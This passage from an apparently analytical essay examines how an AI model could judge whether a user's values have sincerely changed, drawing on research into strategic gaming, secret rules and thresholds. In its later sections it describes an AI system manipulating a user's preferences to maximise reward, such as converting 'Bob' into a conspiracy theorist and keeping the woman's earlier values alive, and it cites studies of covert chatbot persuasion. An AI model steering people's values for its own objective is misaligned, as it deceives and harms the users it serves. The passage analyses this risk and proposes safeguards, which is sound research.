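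Evidence that requires sacrifice is harder to fake. If she kept giving to famine relief after her income fell, that would be more convincing than any questionnaire answer. But the same act is a much greater sacrifice for some people than for others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of American university admissions tests, where access to coaching tends to vary with income and race. A rich woman could buy a high score for generosity, while a poor woman might be unable to show a lifelong conviction. The assistant could reduce this unfairness by comparing gifts with spare income, but it would have to examine a person's finances closely.

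Informants can contradict a false account, but they may have their own interests. The woman's children know her better than anyone, but they would save on school fees if her donations stopped. The charity's staff would want the donations to continue. An old friend with nothing to gain would be a better witness, but the assistant would have to discuss the woman's private convictions with the friend, and the woman might reasonably refuse to allow that.

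Hiding the weights would stop her from targeting the component that is easiest to manipulate, at least at first. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because the rule may leak and people can often work it out from the decisions it produces. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate a hidden rule from the data available to them. The woman would have years to notice what changed the assistant's behaviour. Secrecy would also prevent her from objecting to a rule that was unfair to her, and it is hard to justify using a secret formula to decide what someone may do with her own money.

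The last defence is to limit what the score decides. In the cost model, the Russian fakes memories because the benefit is above 25. We can reduce that benefit without spying on him, for example by avoiding a sharp threshold. Suppose getting all the land back is worth 60 to him, and the share he can reclaim rises evenly from none at an index of 0.35 to all of it at 0.95. An extra 0.10 then gets him one-sixth of the land, worth 10, which is too little to justify faking it. With a threshold at 0.65, the same 0.10 would gain him the full 60.

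*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies a related idea, in which the published rule gives each person a probability of acceptance instead of a yes or no. A lottery would have the same average effect as the sliding scale, but few people would want chance to decide what happens to their estates. Neither method would work if the stakes were high enough. If the land were worth more than 150, as vast estates surely are, each small increase in the index would be worth more than it cost, and he would fake as much as he could.

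The assistant could use the score only to decide whether to ask the woman to wait a month and reread her old reasons before it stops the donations. She would then have little reason to lie. Her earlier self would lose most of the protection she wanted, because the woman at sixty-one could still stop the donations after the month. But this approach requires no permanent archive or secret formula, and it leaves her free to change her mind.

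### Gaming and sincere change

Some of the same behaviour can be sincere. The woman might reread her diaries because she is afraid of losing touch with what she once cared about. If she comes to care about famine again, her score for values should go up, because she has regained the value. The diary would have changed her through her own reasons, in the same way as the reminder that makes her think again about learning Arabic.

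*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies strategic classification in which people can respond to a rule either by gaming it or by really improving. For connectedness, the assistant can look for effects that someone interested only in the score would have no reason to produce. If the woman argues about famine with friends who don't know about the assistant, or keeps giving after the decision has been made, the change is probably real.

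A person can also have a disreputable motive for a real change. Suppose the Russian sets out to lose his ideals. He avoids his radical friends, spends his evenings with other landowners, and after ten years honestly believes that socialism is nonsense. A low score would then be correct, and under a rule that weakened old commitments as the index fell, he would have freed himself without lying. If that seems wrong, the problem is the rule, since a better estimator would also give him a low score.

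An assistant that refused to recognise any change that benefits the person would reject nearly every real change of mind, because nearly all of them serve the person's present wishes. The woman's affection for her grandchildren gives her a motive to seek a low score, but it is also the most likely reason that she has changed. The assistant can treat her motive as a reason to seek evidence from outside the conversation, but should not treat it as evidence that she is lying.

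### The assistant's own influence

The assistant may have more opportunity to shift the score than she does. It chooses which memories to bring up and how to describe her choices, and its objective could reward it for changing her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al.) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but after it makes him a believer, he rates each further one at 100. The total over three steps is 100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him.

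The rule for weighing the woman's instructions could produce a similar incentive. Suppose her index is 0.5, so that continuing the donations is worth 5 and stopping them is worth 6. The assistant can satisfy only one of the two stages, so it can score at most 6. If it persuaded her to assign 6 to continuing and 0 to stopping, it could satisfy both and score 11. Her index would probably also rise, since she would have recovered an old value. An assistant trained to maximise this total would have a reason to keep her as she was at forty-one.

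Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe that for a woman who has had an assistant for twenty years. They also compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. One of the most cautious allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. If two versions want opposite things, doing nothing may be the only policy allowed.

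It is uncertain how much an assistant could change someone's values in practice, but there is some recent evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two answers.

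The covert result is reassuring for a single eight-week period, but twenty years contain about 130 of them. If every period had the same effect and none of it faded, the total would be 4.4 standard deviations, which is hardly believable. If each effect faded before the next began, the total would stay close to 0.034. The experiment doesn't show where the total would fall between these extremes. It also concerned an economic policy, and a conviction about famine might be harder to change, or might come up much more often.

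Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably exaggerate the political danger. But the woman may well ask an assistant she trusts whether she should stop giving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, so the assistant's answer could affect her decision a good deal.

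The woman might not think less of an assistant that had influenced her. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), advice that drew on people's personal circumstances raised the share who reconsidered a decision from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. Their opinion of the AI hardly changed, although they reported feeling more influenced by it. Asking the woman whether she trusts her assistant would therefore reveal little about its influence, though she might reveal more if asked about that influence directly. The assistant should also log its advice about famine and her grandchildren along with its reminders. A separate system, with no stake in which instruction prevails, should make the estimate.
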